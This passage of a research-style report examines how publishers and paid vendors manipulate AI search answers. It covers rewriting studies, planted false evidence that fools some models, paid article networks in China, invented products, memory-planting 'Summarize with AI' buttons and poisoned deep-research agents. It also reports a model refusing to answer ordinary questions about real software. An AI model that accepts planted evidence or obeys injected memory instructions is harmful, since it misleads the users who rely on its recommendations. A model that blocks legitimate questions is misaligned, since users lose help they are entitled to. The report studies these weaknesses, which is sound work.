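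Reading a page usually doesn't reveal that one of its claims is false. "Independent tests found that this filter removes 99% of lead" reads the same whether or not the tests took place. A model can compare the claim with other pages, but for a new product there may be none. A page's owner can also publish a false claim by accident. Several GEO methods have a language model add statistics or quotations to a page, and the model may invent some that nobody checks.

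Knowing the facts about the product would not show whether a page is an attempt at manipulation. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* that an AI answer usually shows only the address of the page it cites, not who paid for the page, who owns the account that posted it, or why it was posted. A post that praises a product might be ordinary marketing, SEO or a paid attempt to influence AI answers. They argue that nobody should label a single page as paid GEO without outside evidence.

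### Does better wording help?

If persuasion worked well, both honest and dishonest publishers would rewrite their pages for AI search. Puerto and colleagues tested whether it does, using about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. Some queries asked for product recommendations, and others asked about the news or matters of debate. For each query, a language model received a list of up to ten documents and wrote an answer that cited them. The researchers then rewrote a document using one of the GEO methods and checked whether the model cited it earlier in its answer.

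With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant improvement, all in recommendations of shop products or video games. None did with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best method put a short summary at the top of the document. For shop products, it moved the citation up by 0.36 places on average. The position didn't change in 61% of cases, improved in 26% and got worse in 13%.

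Putting the document first in the list moved its citation up by 2.77 places, nearly eight times as much as the best rewriting method. A publisher who wants a model to cite their page more prominently would therefore do better to spend the effort on ordinary SEO.

This result does not necessarily contradict Aggarwal's, because the two studies measured different things. A model can write more words about a page without citing it any earlier. Puerto and colleagues point out that Aggarwal's figures generally fall when adjusted for position.

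The small gains also shrank when several documents in the list used the same method, and came close to zero when all ten did. The positions in a list of ten always average 5.5, so the documents can't all move up. As in the two-site game, the spending would largely cancel out, though readers might get clearer pages.

#### Rewritten pages that retrieval misses

Puerto and colleagues gave the model a fixed list, so a rewritten document could not drop out of it. In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made this possible. They built a search system with 171,003 web pages and 2,700 queries in nine subject areas. One program retrieved up to 100 candidates by matching words, another reranked them and kept ten, and GPT-5 mini wrote the answer. For each query, they picked one of those ten pages at random, rewrote it by one of ten methods, put it back in the collection and ran the whole search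 again.

| What the researchers rewrote | In the top 20 at retrieval | In the top 10 after reranking | Cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Main text | 53% | 84% | 47% |
| Titles, descriptions, headings and similar labels | 71% | 83% | 52% |
| Both | 67% | 75% | 48% |

Rewriting the main text made a page less likely to be cited, on average. Some methods replaced the words that people search for. One changed "eating" to "alimentary routines" and "sleeping" to "somnolence". AutoGEO, which follows rules learned from what AI search systems tend to cite, had the worst results. It made pages much longer and cut the citation rate from 50% to 39%.

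The loss at retrieval depended partly on the word-matching program. Rewriting reduced the number of pages in the top 20 by 9% with word matching, but by only 2% when Kim and colleagues used a program that compares meanings. The reranking figures also overstate the harm from rewriting, because every page in the test began in the top ten and so could drop out but not move in. Some pages would probably have dropped out after any change, because the candidates were close in relevance.

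Shopping was the only subject in which every method reduced the citation rate, which weakens the case for selling GEO to shops. Product pages may already suit the people who search for them, so rewriting them can easily make them worse.

The researchers also designed their own method, which puts the main names and figures into titles and headings, states the main claim at the start of the text and keeps each paragraph on topic. It raised the citation rate from 50% to 58%. So rewriting can help, but this method is mostly ordinary SEO and clear writing.

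### False evidence

Persuasive wording has a small effect on a model's answer, but false evidence can have a large one. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how often models recommend a product or service because planted pages praise it. (Yimeng Chen led this study and Pei Chen led the study of spam sites.) The researchers wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and for each one chose a brand for the planted pages to promote.

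Thirteen models answered the questions using a search tool. The tool returned ten Google results, but planted pages replaced the first result or the first three. Searches unrelated to the planted pages returned only real results, so a model could check the claim. The researchers counted how many answers recommended the brand.

| What the researchers planted | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
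|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False claim in the search snippet only | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page that poses as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Fake institution, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Hidden instructions almost never worked. Hidden text was much more effective on Gemini 3 Flash when it contained false evidence instead of instructions. The researchers think this is because safety training teaches models to refuse suspicious instructions, while false evidence contains no instructions to refuse and the model draws the conclusion itself.

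The results varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not recommend the brand in any of its 264 tests with planted pages, and GPT-5.4 mini recommended it in two. Gemini 3 Flash recommended it in 31.4%. Newer or more expensive models were not always safer. Gemini 3.5 Flash still recommended the brand in 25.8% of tests, and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro in 21.2%.

False evidence was more convincing when it came from several sources that looked different. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the brand in 39% of tests with one planted page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same source had almost no effect, and neither did moving the planted pages from the top of the ten results to the bottom. Puerto and colleagues found that position matters a great deal, but they tested older models and measured which genuine document a model cited first. Page order may have less effect on whether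 a model accepts a claim than on which document it cites first.

Counting recommendations also misses some of the influence. The researchers scored how far each answer moved towards the planted claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the fake institution and the pages that cited it, 15% of the answers that did not recommend the brand still scored at least 0.3.

#### Resistance that depends on the subject

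Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini seem to have resisted for different reasons. Claude often identified the planted pages as possibly coordinated and based its answers on the other pages. GPT-5.4 mini searched less than the other robust models, and the researchers suggest that it relied more on what it had learned in training.

That would explain a result from a smaller test. OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people can extend with add-ons called skills. When three planted pages recommended an invented skill, GPT-5.4 mini accepted it and gave the command to install it in all ten tests. In a wider test covering OpenClaw and two similar products, it accepted 17 of 18 invented skills, and the more advanced GPT-5.5 accepted 16. The models probably knew much less about new software add-ons than about tax and headaches, so they had less reason to doubt the pages.

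Claude accepted none of the invented skills, but its caution also made it less helpful. Even with no planted pages, it gave no useful answer to any of the ten OpenClaw questions, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its real skills. A model that rejects everything unfamiliar can't help people find new products, even though this protects it from being fooled about them.

GPT-5.4 mini also wrote the planted pages and judged the answers, which could have favoured it. The pattern held when Claude rewrote the pages, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the judgements in a sample. More importantly, the researchers put the planted pages straight into the search results, so their percentages describe only the last step of AI search, after a page has been retrieved.

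### An invented concept, cited within a week

Liu and colleagues studied retrieval on the live web, using ten AI search tools from the United States and China. They first collected 17,211 citations to see which sites the tools rely on. Each tool's 20 most-cited sites received a large share of its citations, from 20.5% for DeepSeek to 70.8% for Wenxin, the AI service of the Chinese search company Baidu. Reddit was the most-cited site for Google's AI search and Grok, and YouTube was for Perplexity. Many of these sites publish whatever their users post. The researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 such platforms, and met no more than moderate obstacles on 15 of them.

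They then published 27 articles on nine platforms in April 2026. The articles covered three subjects: an invented concept, an opinion on a widely discussed topic, and an invented product. Each article contained distinctive phrases or figures that had not appeared in the tools' answers before, so the researchers could recognise them if they turned up later. They asked the tools about each subject every day for a week.

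| Subject | Tools that cited the articles | Answers that cited them | Answers that repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion on a familiar topic | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages cover only tools that cited the articles, starting from the day each tool first cited one. Across all tools over the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

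Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, told SEO readers that four English-web tools had cited the concept and that other topics mostly failed. This is a fair description of the first experiment, but a second was more successful. The researchers invented ten more subjects, including foods, places and forms of entertainment, and published one article about each subject on each of three platforms. Nine of the ten subjects appeared in at least one tool's answers. Across all 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited the articles and 28.8% repeated a planted detail.

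The choice of platform mattered a lot. In five further pairs of similar articles, the researchers put one on a site that the tools often cite and the other elsewhere. The article on the often-cited site appeared first every time. On less-cited sites, the best result took 20 articles, and 40 articles on the researchers' own WordPress site received no citations within a week. This puts a small business that publishes only on its own website at a disadvantage. A company can also benefit from a site's standing without owning the site, as in parasite SEO on newspaper sites.

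Publishing more articles on one favoured site brought more citations, but with diminishing returns. A subject with one article got 24 citations and a subject with 20 articles got 128. The researchers used a different invented subject for each number of articles, so differences between the subjects may explain some of the increase.

False information can also remain in AI answers after its source is deleted. When the researchers deleted their 27 articles after 11 days, citations fell but did not stop. Doubao, a Chinese AI tool, was still citing articles about the invented concept four days later, probably because it was using stored copies.

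#### Manipulation or scarce information?

Alyukov and colleagues argued in 2025 that scarce information explains much of what looks like manipulation. On this view, a chatbot may cite a dubious page because few other pages address the question, even if no one has manipulated the chatbot.

The invented concept is an extreme case. If only nine pages on a subject exist, all by the same authors, a tool that reads ten pages can hardly avoid them. On a topic with thousands of pages, those nine would have to outrank almost all the others to be read. Older forms of manipulation had the same weakness. Google bombing worked best with obscure phrases, and fake clicks have the greatest effect on rare searches.

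Scarcity does not explain all the results. Only three tools cited the invented product, although it had no more history on the web than the invented concept. The questions may account for the difference. Many sources can answer a question about which product to buy, even if one of the products is new, while only one can explain a made-up term. The result may depend on how many pages answer the question, not how many mention the subject. Liu and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the cause, because the novelty of the subject, the competition and the type of question all changed together.

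Plentiful information also does not protect an answer once planted pages have reached the model. In the test by Chen, Ren and colleagues, seven of the ten results were real pages about well-known subjects, but when the three planted sources appeared independent, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the planted brand in 73% of tests. A large supply of genuine pages seems to help more at retrieval, where it makes planted pages harder to find, than when the model writes the answer.

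A publisher can also use scarcity to manipulate answers. Like Demand Media, it can look for questions that few pages answer. It can also coin a term, publish the first pages about it and get AI tools to repeat its definition. This is useful if the term describes something real and the pages are accurate. If not, the tool has no better pages to compare them with.

Liu and colleagues could be confident that their articles caused the citations because they had checked the tools' answers and the web before publishing. An outsider who finds an AI answer citing a doubtful page rarely has such a record, so the citation could be the result of a deliberate campaign, or the tool could have cited the page because no other page answered the question.

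## Who already pays to appear in AI answers?

The companies known to pay to appear in AI answers mostly sell ordinary things, such as bicycles, face masks and exam courses. Few people who read an AI answer click through to a company's website, so these companies are mainly paying to be mentioned.

### What a mention is worth

AI tools still send shops few visitors. In *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, Kaiser and Schulze (2026) examined Google Analytics records for the year to July 2025 from 973 websites with combined sales of about $20 billion. Links in ChatGPT's answers brought less than 0.2% of their visits. Google's organic results brought about 200 times as many.

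Those visitors were also less likely to buy. After allowing for differences between websites, devices and months, Kaiser and Schulze found that visitors from organic search results were 13% more likely to buy than visitors from ChatGPT, and visitors from affiliate links were 86% more likely. Only visitors from paid social media advertisements were less likely to buy than ChatGPT's. But on websites for complicated purchases, such as vehicles, finance and business services, ChatGPT's visitors bought more often than visitors from organic search, perhaps because a chatbot can do the work of comparing such products.

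Newer figures look better for AI. In July 2026, visitors who came to American shops from AI tools were 60% more likely to buy than other visitors and brought in 53% more revenue per visit, according to Adobe data reported by Digital Commerce 360 (2026). By September the figures were 90% and 83% (Sugue, 2026). A year before, other visits had been worth 128% more than AI visits (Adobe, 2026). These figures fit the earlier study fairly well, since its data stop in July 2025 and Adobe's AI visitors have bought more often than others in every month since September 2025.

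Adobe offers a tool that checks how much of a web page AI models can read, so it benefits when shops worry about traffic from AI. Visitors from chatbots may also be ready to buy because they have already compared products. Someone who compared five water filters in a chatbot before visiting the shop might have bought the same one after comparing them on Google.

AI tools send websites few visitors, but the number is growing. AI traffic to American shops on Cyber Monday rose 91% in a year, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Conductor, a company that sells SEO software, estimated in 2025 that AI tools sent only 1.08% of visits to websites in ten industries, according to Search Engine Land's *AI sends 1% of website traffic*. If that share has doubled since, and each visit is worth 83% more than other visits, AI tools would bring in about 4% of a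 shop's online revenue.

Counting clicks misses part of the value of appearing in ChatGPT's answers, though. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a water filter, reads a brand name, types it into Google and buys. Most shops' software credits the sale to the last link the buyer followed, which in this case came from Google. Kaiser and Schulze accept that their figures therefore understate ChatGPT's role. More than 20% of the clicks that leave ChatGPT go to Google, according to a Semrush study described in Search Engine Land's *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google*. Some of those clicks probably come from people looking up what they have just read about.

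The value of a mention therefore depends on sales, wherever they happen:

value of a mention = people who read the answer × share who buy because of it × profit per sale

In an invented example, 10,000 people a month ask for a compact water filter, 2% of them buy a particular brand because the answer named it, and each sale earns $30. The mention is then worth $6,000 a month. If 1% of readers clicked and one in twenty of those bought, a company that counted only sales from clicks would see five sales and $150. The 2% is hard to measure, so vendors can suggest a generous figure.

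An answer also names only a few firms. On a results page, a product in fifth place still gets some clicks, but if an answer recommends three filters, the maker of the fourth gets nothing. If two equally good firms compete for the last place in the answer, the winner gets the whole $6,000 a month. As in the two-site game, either firm would gain from spending up to half of that, or $3,000 a month.

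### What vendors charge

The trade is easiest to see in China, where vendors advertise openly. The Shanghai news site Sixth Tone found three-month subscriptions on shopping sites such as Taobao and JD.com for between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765), according to China Media Project (2026), a research group that follows the Chinese media. In the invented example, the cheapest subscription would pay for itself if it raised the chance of a mention by three percentage points, and the most expensive would need to raise it by about 26.

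One vendor told the state broadcaster, CCTV, that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform. It can't keep that promise if four of its clients sell the same thing. The vendor's founder, whom CCTV called Li, seemed to understand that the competing businesses he sells to face a prisoner's dilemma. He said businesses "all hope others won't engage in AI poisoning" while they do it themselves.

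The market research firm iiMedia estimated China's GEO industry at almost 35 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025, up 67% in a year, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). That would buy about a million of the most expensive three-month subscriptions, so the estimate probably covers much more than the kind of service CCTV investigated.

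Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation of the trade, describes a typical job. The vendor and client agree on which AI tools and buyer questions to target. The vendor collects material about the company, writes articles, and publishes them on news sites that take payment and through accounts on big web portals. One vendor's employee said news sites carry more weight with AI models, but the portal accounts are cheaper and accept articles that news sites would reject.

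The buyers are often small or new brands that can't afford to advertise on the big platforms and that AI tools would otherwise seldom mention. Sellers of health products, cosmetics and therapeutic gadgets are also keen, because their profit margins are high and their industries have loose standards. One boiler maker in Qingdao bought a six-month package and, according to The Star, then appeared at the top when people asked various assistants to recommend a boiler.

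To show that the job is done, the vendor asks the AI tools about the product before and after. Beijing Youth Daily reports that if the brand was missing at first and now appears, the vendor considers the work basically delivered. This is a poor test, because the same tool often gives different answers to the same question. Suppose an unknown brand already has a 20% chance of appearing in any one answer. A vendor who asks five tools once each has a 67% chance of finding it in at least one, even if the articles had no effect.

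### Tracing one network

To investigate this trade, Tang and colleagues ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial GEO vendor and looked at which accounts published them. One account was on Bilibili, a video site that also carries articles, and the other was on 360kuai, a content platform whose owner also runs the 360 search engine.

An unlabelled paid article looks like any other, so these two were the only ones the researchers knew were paid for. But a paid article has to name the client. The researchers therefore collected everything else the two accounts had published, picked out the obscure companies the articles promoted, and searched for other accounts that had used those names in article titles. They added an account to their list if it had published since the start of 2025 and met at least one of three conditions: it promoted several clients, it shared a title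 about a client with another account, or it posted about a client within a day of at least two others. They then searched for the companies that the new accounts promoted, and repeated the process on both platforms and on Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform, until they found few new accounts.

This produced a network of 3,755 accounts. The researchers analysed articles from 1,985 of them and counted 466,357 paid placements, though "paid" is an inference for all but the first two. Only 11% of the placements have a known client's name in the title. Software classified the others, mostly from the wording of their titles, and a person who checked 153 articles agreed with it on 89% of them.

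The rule for accounts is harder to judge. A person checked 72 accounts and decided that 65 belonged to the network. The rule had accepted 60 of those 65, but also five of the seven that didn't belong. Seven is too few to estimate how many accounts on the full list don't belong. The list is also incomplete, since the researchers estimate that they found about two thirds of the Bilibili accounts their method could reach.

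Hardly anyone reads the network's articles on Bilibili, where its median account has nine followers. Many accounts have names like those of news outlets or experts, and they mix the placements with reposted news. The accounts were rarely personal blogs before. On Bilibili, 68% of them (excluding those that mainly promote cars) published a placement as their first article. The number of these accounts active each year rose from 349 in 2024 to 850 in 2025, and their placements grew 2.8-fold.

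Most of the growth was in listicles. Each has a buyer's question as its title, such as which brand of liver-support tablets is best, and ranks several products with the client's at the top. Listicles rose from 16% of placements on these accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. One title template, a top ten of anti-wrinkle skincare, appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. Some pairs of accounts on different platforms copied each other's titles, typically within about half an hour.

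Among lesser-known clients, consumer goods accounted for 36% of placements, health products for 17%, financial services for 14%, and beauty and education for 13% each. Some of these placements risk more harm than a poor purchase. One page that assistants cited advised liver patients to choose a brand with clear clinical data, gave the client as its example, and told them to keep taking the pills.

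#### How often assistants cited the network

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine AI assistants nine questions that a buyer might ask, in most cases three times each. They chose questions that the network's articles target, about products and services from road bikes to private hospitals. The researchers applied three tests to the 1,580 different cited pages that they could open. The strict test counted a page only if one of the network's accounts had written it. The extended test added pages on other sites with a matching title or byline, to catch copies. The broad test added any page that named the client.

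| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| All nine assistants | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% |

The 20% figure is an upper limit, because it would include an honest newspaper review of a client's bicycle. The strict figure misses copies and accounts that the researchers never found, but it also includes a few genuine news outlets. Without those outlets and some false matches, the strict and extended figures fall to 3.9% and 5.8%. The paper's statement that every assistant cites the network's articles is too strong for ChatGPT, because its 16% consists entirely of pages that only name a client.

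These shares also describe questions that the network was trying to influence, so they don't mean that one in twenty citations in AI search, or even in Chinese-language AI search, comes from paid articles.

Where an article appears seems to matter more than who follows the account. Wenxin took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, which belongs to the same company. Assistants cited 13 of the network's 62 Baijiahao accounts that had promoted these clients, compared with four of 391 on Bilibili. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they planted articles about invented subjects, and their own website did worst.

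Some of the network's claims appeared in AI answers almost word for word. A bicycle maker had 1,185 placements from 188 accounts, many of which described a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle brands, with the client as king. When asked to rank road bikes, Wenxin repeated this in two out of three answers. Gemini also repeated it, drawing on an article by one of the network's accounts. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

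#### Did the payments work?

For a second set of questions, Tang and colleagues chose 14 lesser-known clients with long campaigns and asked eight assistants for a recommendation in each client's category. Of the 334 answers, 52% named the client and 68% named a leading brand that the researchers had picked beforehand for comparison. Appearing in 52% of answers looks like a good return for a little-known company.

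The study measured how often the network's pages and clients turned up in AI answers. This doesn't show that paying worked, because nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these clients if they had paid nothing. Some have genuine press coverage and might have been named anyway, while others may have paid because AI tools rarely mentioned them. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to ask the same questions before and after a campaign, preferably for brands chosen at random, or use a product with no other history. The gap between clients and leaders is also uncertain because the study used only 14 questions. Its estimate ranges from 37 points below the leaders to seven points above them.

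Publishing more articles made no visible difference. Among the 14 clients, those with more placements over the previous year were no more likely to appear in answers. The researchers then tried 40 other clients, divided into four groups by how much they had published. Answers named the client in 11 of 30 cases in the group that had published least, and in 11 of 29, 5 of 30 and 13 of 30 cases in the groups that had published progressively more. The type of product mattered far more. Answers almost always named the client in categories such as exam preparation and home storage devices, and hardly ever in ones such as cat food and air conditioners.

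A vendor might reply that clients buy the most articles where the competition is hardest, which would hide a real effect. It is also possible that a few articles on the right platform produce all the benefit and the next thousand add nothing.

The association between citations and mentions is stronger. In the first set of questions, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page named it, and 15% of the time otherwise. One would expect this difference if the articles worked, but a well-known brand would also appear in both the pages and the answers without paying anyone.

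A poor public record was harder to hide. The network had published articles defending a stock-advice firm that regulators had punished. When the researchers asked whether the firm was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned the penalty.

The results for some assistants are also out of date. For ChatGPT, the researchers used GPT-4o in some tests and GPT-4o mini in others, both from 2024, and for Gemini they used 2.5 Flash. They reached these models through other companies' developer services, not the apps that people use. They tested Wenxin and the other Chinese assistants in the study through their public websites, so those results are a better guide to what users saw. They could not test Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, because it blocks access from abroad.

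### The wristband that did not exist

Seven months before those tests, on 15 March 2026, the Chinese broadcaster CCTV showed a more dramatic demonstration in its annual programme exposing companies that cheat consumers. The programme had an industry insider invent a smart wristband called the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". The insider then used GEO software sold openly online to produce articles about the wristband, including reviews by made-up customers and experts.

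Within hours, a popular chatbot was recommending the Apollo-9, according to China Media Project, and three days later several chatbots were. Some people still received the recommendation a day after the broadcast, though later that week The Star reported that most chatbots said the product wasn't real.

The programme showed that the trick can work, but not how often. Television producers need a demonstration that succeeds, and viewers did not learn how many chatbots left out the wristband. In a more careful test by Liu and colleagues the following month, only three of ten AI tools cited articles about an invented product. The tools' makers may have tightened their systems after the broadcast, or the wristband's success may have been due to chance.

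The trade continued, and Beijing Youth Daily found in June that the exposure had made it better known. Some vendors that had offered to influence a model's answers now talked instead about "source management" and improving how accurately AI models understand a brand.

The network that Tang and colleagues studied also kept going, with no fall in the number of accounts publishing each month, but its titles changed. Ranked lists had been CCTV's main example, and the share of Bilibili placements with a ranking in the title fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. The share with a title phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. Not every account adapted, since the median account's share of ranking titles hardly changed.

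The bicycle maker's campaign kept using rankings all summer. In early September it switched, and 71 of its next 80 placements took other forms. Many warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading, then explained the client's "real" position. The change came around the time of an official bulletin against GEO marketing, but the researchers couldn't show that the bulletin caused it. The clients may have wanted something new. Either way, a filter that looked for ranked lists would have caught much less of the network in September than it had in December, although the same kinds of accounts were selling the same service.

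### Ranking yourself first

A company can publish a flattering list on its own blog, without a network of accounts. It might title the list "the best payroll software" and put its own product first. Readers of the blog can see who wrote the list and discount the ranking, but someone reading an AI answer based on it may see only the ranking and a small link.

Even an absurd claim can get a small brand into AI answers. A little-known Chinese liquor company placed articles on minor websites claiming that its liquor had the highest overall score of any spirit, ahead of Moutai and Wuliangye, two of the country's most famous brands. Beijing Youth Daily reported that several AI platforms then listed the company among the top ten brands.

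GEO vendors also promote themselves this way. The network studied by Tang and colleagues published 2,628 placements advertising GEO services from 2025 onwards. When the researchers asked the assistants which GEO vendors are good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that the network promotes, and one vendor appeared in 17. This result is probably the trade's best advertisement, although few independent sites review GEO vendors, so the assistants had few other sources to draw on.

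Deana Burke, an American marketer, tried to get an invented deodorant called Morrowen into AI answers at little cost. According to MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026), she bought a web address, put up a simple site with three pages of text and wrote one article on the newsletter platform Substack. *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf* reports that after three weeks, ChatGPT put Morrowen first in all four answers to questions about skin irritation from baking soda and magnesium, once ahead of a real brand backed by clinical studies.

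Thirteen broader queries, such as ones about the best deodorant, never produced the brand, and neither did Claude or Gemini. MediaPost's summary says that "ChatGPT and other LLMs" recommended it, which doesn't match the detailed results. Four questions are a tiny sample, but the pattern agrees with the larger tests. An unknown brand does best on questions that few other pages answer, and worst on those that attract the most buyers. Models can readily recommend an unknown company once it appears in their search results. In a simulation reported by ConsumerAffairs (2026), six of nine models recommended an invented company in at least 94% of runs when it appeared beside five real ones.

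Criminals can profit from the same gap. The British shoe shop Russell & Bromley stopped trading as a separate retailer after it went into administration in January 2026, but people kept looking for its website. Fraudsters built copies of it, and some appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results, according to a Guardian report summarised by Android Authority. Customers lost money and exposed their card details. The fraudsters may have been targeting ordinary search engines and reached ChatGPT by accident, since a convincing fake shop needs little change to work on either.

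### Buttons that plant a recommendation

Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a request already typed in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these requests also include instructions to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it in future.

Many assistants now have a memory that keeps notes about a user from one conversation to the next. If the assistant follows the button's instruction, the company's claim becomes one of those notes. Microsoft gives the invented example of a finance chief who clicks such a button on a blog post and, weeks later, asks the same assistant to compare cloud computing suppliers. The assistant recommends the company from the blog, and the finance chief has no reason to connect the recommendation with the click.

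Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in more than a dozen industries including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Some requests were meant to store a whole sales pitch, not just a favourable mention. The buttons are easy to add because free tools generate them. One tool was advertised as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

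Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft also sells an assistant, Copilot, and had been adding protections to it. The number of companies is a minimum, because the researchers saw only links sent by email.

The method could still be harder to block than instructions hidden on a web page, which almost never worked on the models that Chen, Ren and colleagues tested. An assistant can learn to distrust commands in a page it is reading, but here the command arrives in the user's own message, which the assistant is supposed to follow.

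The businesses that used this technique were established and acted under their own names, which is striking because penalties should leave most manipulation to people with disposable websites. They presumably saw it as ordinary marketing, or didn't expect anyone to check what the button contained. JCPenney's contractor may have thought much the same about its links.

### Sites funded by advertising

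Some advertisers pay for AI search without meaning to. They often buy space through automated systems and don't choose every website where their ads appear, so some of their money goes to sites full of low-quality AI-written articles. According to the advertising measurement firm DoubleVerify, there were more than five times as many of these sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and their traffic had quadrupled (Flynn and Fischer, 2026, *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*).

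DoubleVerify also counts advertising requests, which a page sends when it has a space to fill with an advertisement. Requests from these sites rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. The money may still be modest. If advertisers had filled every space at a hypothetical price of $1 per thousand, all the sites together would have earned $834,000 in September. The average site was also getting less traffic than a year before, because the number of sites had grown faster than visits.

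Flynn and Fischer connect the rise to the competition to influence chatbots, but it's unclear whether these sites depend on AI answers, since they earn money only when people open the page. The traffic figures don't show where the visitors came from, and many could have come from ordinary search results and social media. DoubleVerify sells protection against bad advertising space, so it has a reason to look hard for such space, and part of the increase may come from better detection.

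AI-written articles are so cheap that a handful of visits can pay for one, and the site's operator doesn't care whether readers came from Bing, Facebook or a citation in a chatbot's answer.

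## Can AI search providers keep manipulated pages out of their answers?

Google and Microsoft now ban attempts to manipulate their AI answers, but they reveal little about how they enforce the ban. Researchers have tested filters that might keep manipulated pages out. The best filters catch most attacks in the researchers' own tests, but also penalise some legitimate pages.

### The providers' rules

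Google's spam policies have mentioned AI answers since May 2026. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) linked the change to a BBC investigation, which found that misleading pages could influence AI Overviews and other major chatbots. On the day of the change, Google (2026) published a guide for site owners who want to appear in its AI features, so it accepts that aim and objects only to some of the methods.

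In June, Google began its second spam update of the year, which enforced its existing policies, including the one on AI answers. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* notes that Google has not explained how it will enforce that policy. It could use a dedicated update, or rely on manual reviews and SpamBrain, its automated spam detection system. It is also unclear how Google distinguishes earned mentions from engineered ones.

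Microsoft's rules are more specific. According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft rewrote its Bing guidelines in February 2026 and expanded a brief mention of prompt injection into a full section on AI manipulation. The rule on keyword stuffing now also covers language designed to trigger citations. Microsoft defines GEO as a legitimate activity in the guidelines and advises publishers to keep each page to one subject, state facts directly and put essential information near the top. It describes Bing's ranking algorithms as its main tool against manipulation.

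In *Publishers and Developers*, OpenAI tells publishers that "any public website can appear in ChatGPT search" and asks them not to block its crawler. According to PPC Land's *How brands manipulate ChatGPT to dominate AI search results*, OpenAI also says it works to detect and disrupt low-credibility sources and suspected covert influence.

OpenAI may be doing some of that work by limiting which websites ChatGPT searches. *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale* (Willison, 2026) reports tracking data from Promptwatch, a company that sells GEO tools, showing that ChatGPT began restricting many more of its searches to particular websites in August, around the launch of GPT-5.6. An analyst writing in Search Engine Journal thinks this is an early measure against spam. OpenAI may have had other reasons, but the change would still shut out unknown websites.

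A Google spokesman said the company's AI features rely on ranking systems it has improved for years to counter tricks such as keyword stuffing, according to PPC Land. These systems probably help, since spam made for Google rarely reached the AI answers that Chen, Hong and colleagues tested. They help less when the manipulated text is on a page that deserves its ranking.

### One comment on a popular page

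*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), a Cornell Tech study, tested three open-source deep-research agents on 176 questions across 11 subjects. These agents are AI tools that answer a question by running many searches and writing a report with sources. They repeatedly retrieved the same pages, so running many searches may not protect them from a single bad page. Sites where users write the content, such as Reddit and YouTube, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages they retrieved.

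The researchers' software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the snippet from one such page, recommending an invented company or product. Nothing was posted online. If an agent's searches did not return that page, its results were not altered.

| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports that named the invention, among those runs | Reports that named it, among all runs |
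|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The text still worked in 30% to 53% of the runs that retrieved it when it was added to whole Reddit threads, where it made up less than 4% of what the agents read. Results varied by subject, with reports often naming an invented roadside assistance service but seldom an invented cryptocurrency. In a separate test of 460 questions about medical supplements, 10% of reports recommended a compound that does not exist.

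All three agents used GPT-4o mini, an old model, and a newer one might be harder to mislead. The products most people use may also be less exposed. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini's deep-research tool and 0.4% in OpenAI's. Zhang and colleagues could not attack those products without publishing false recommendations on the real web.

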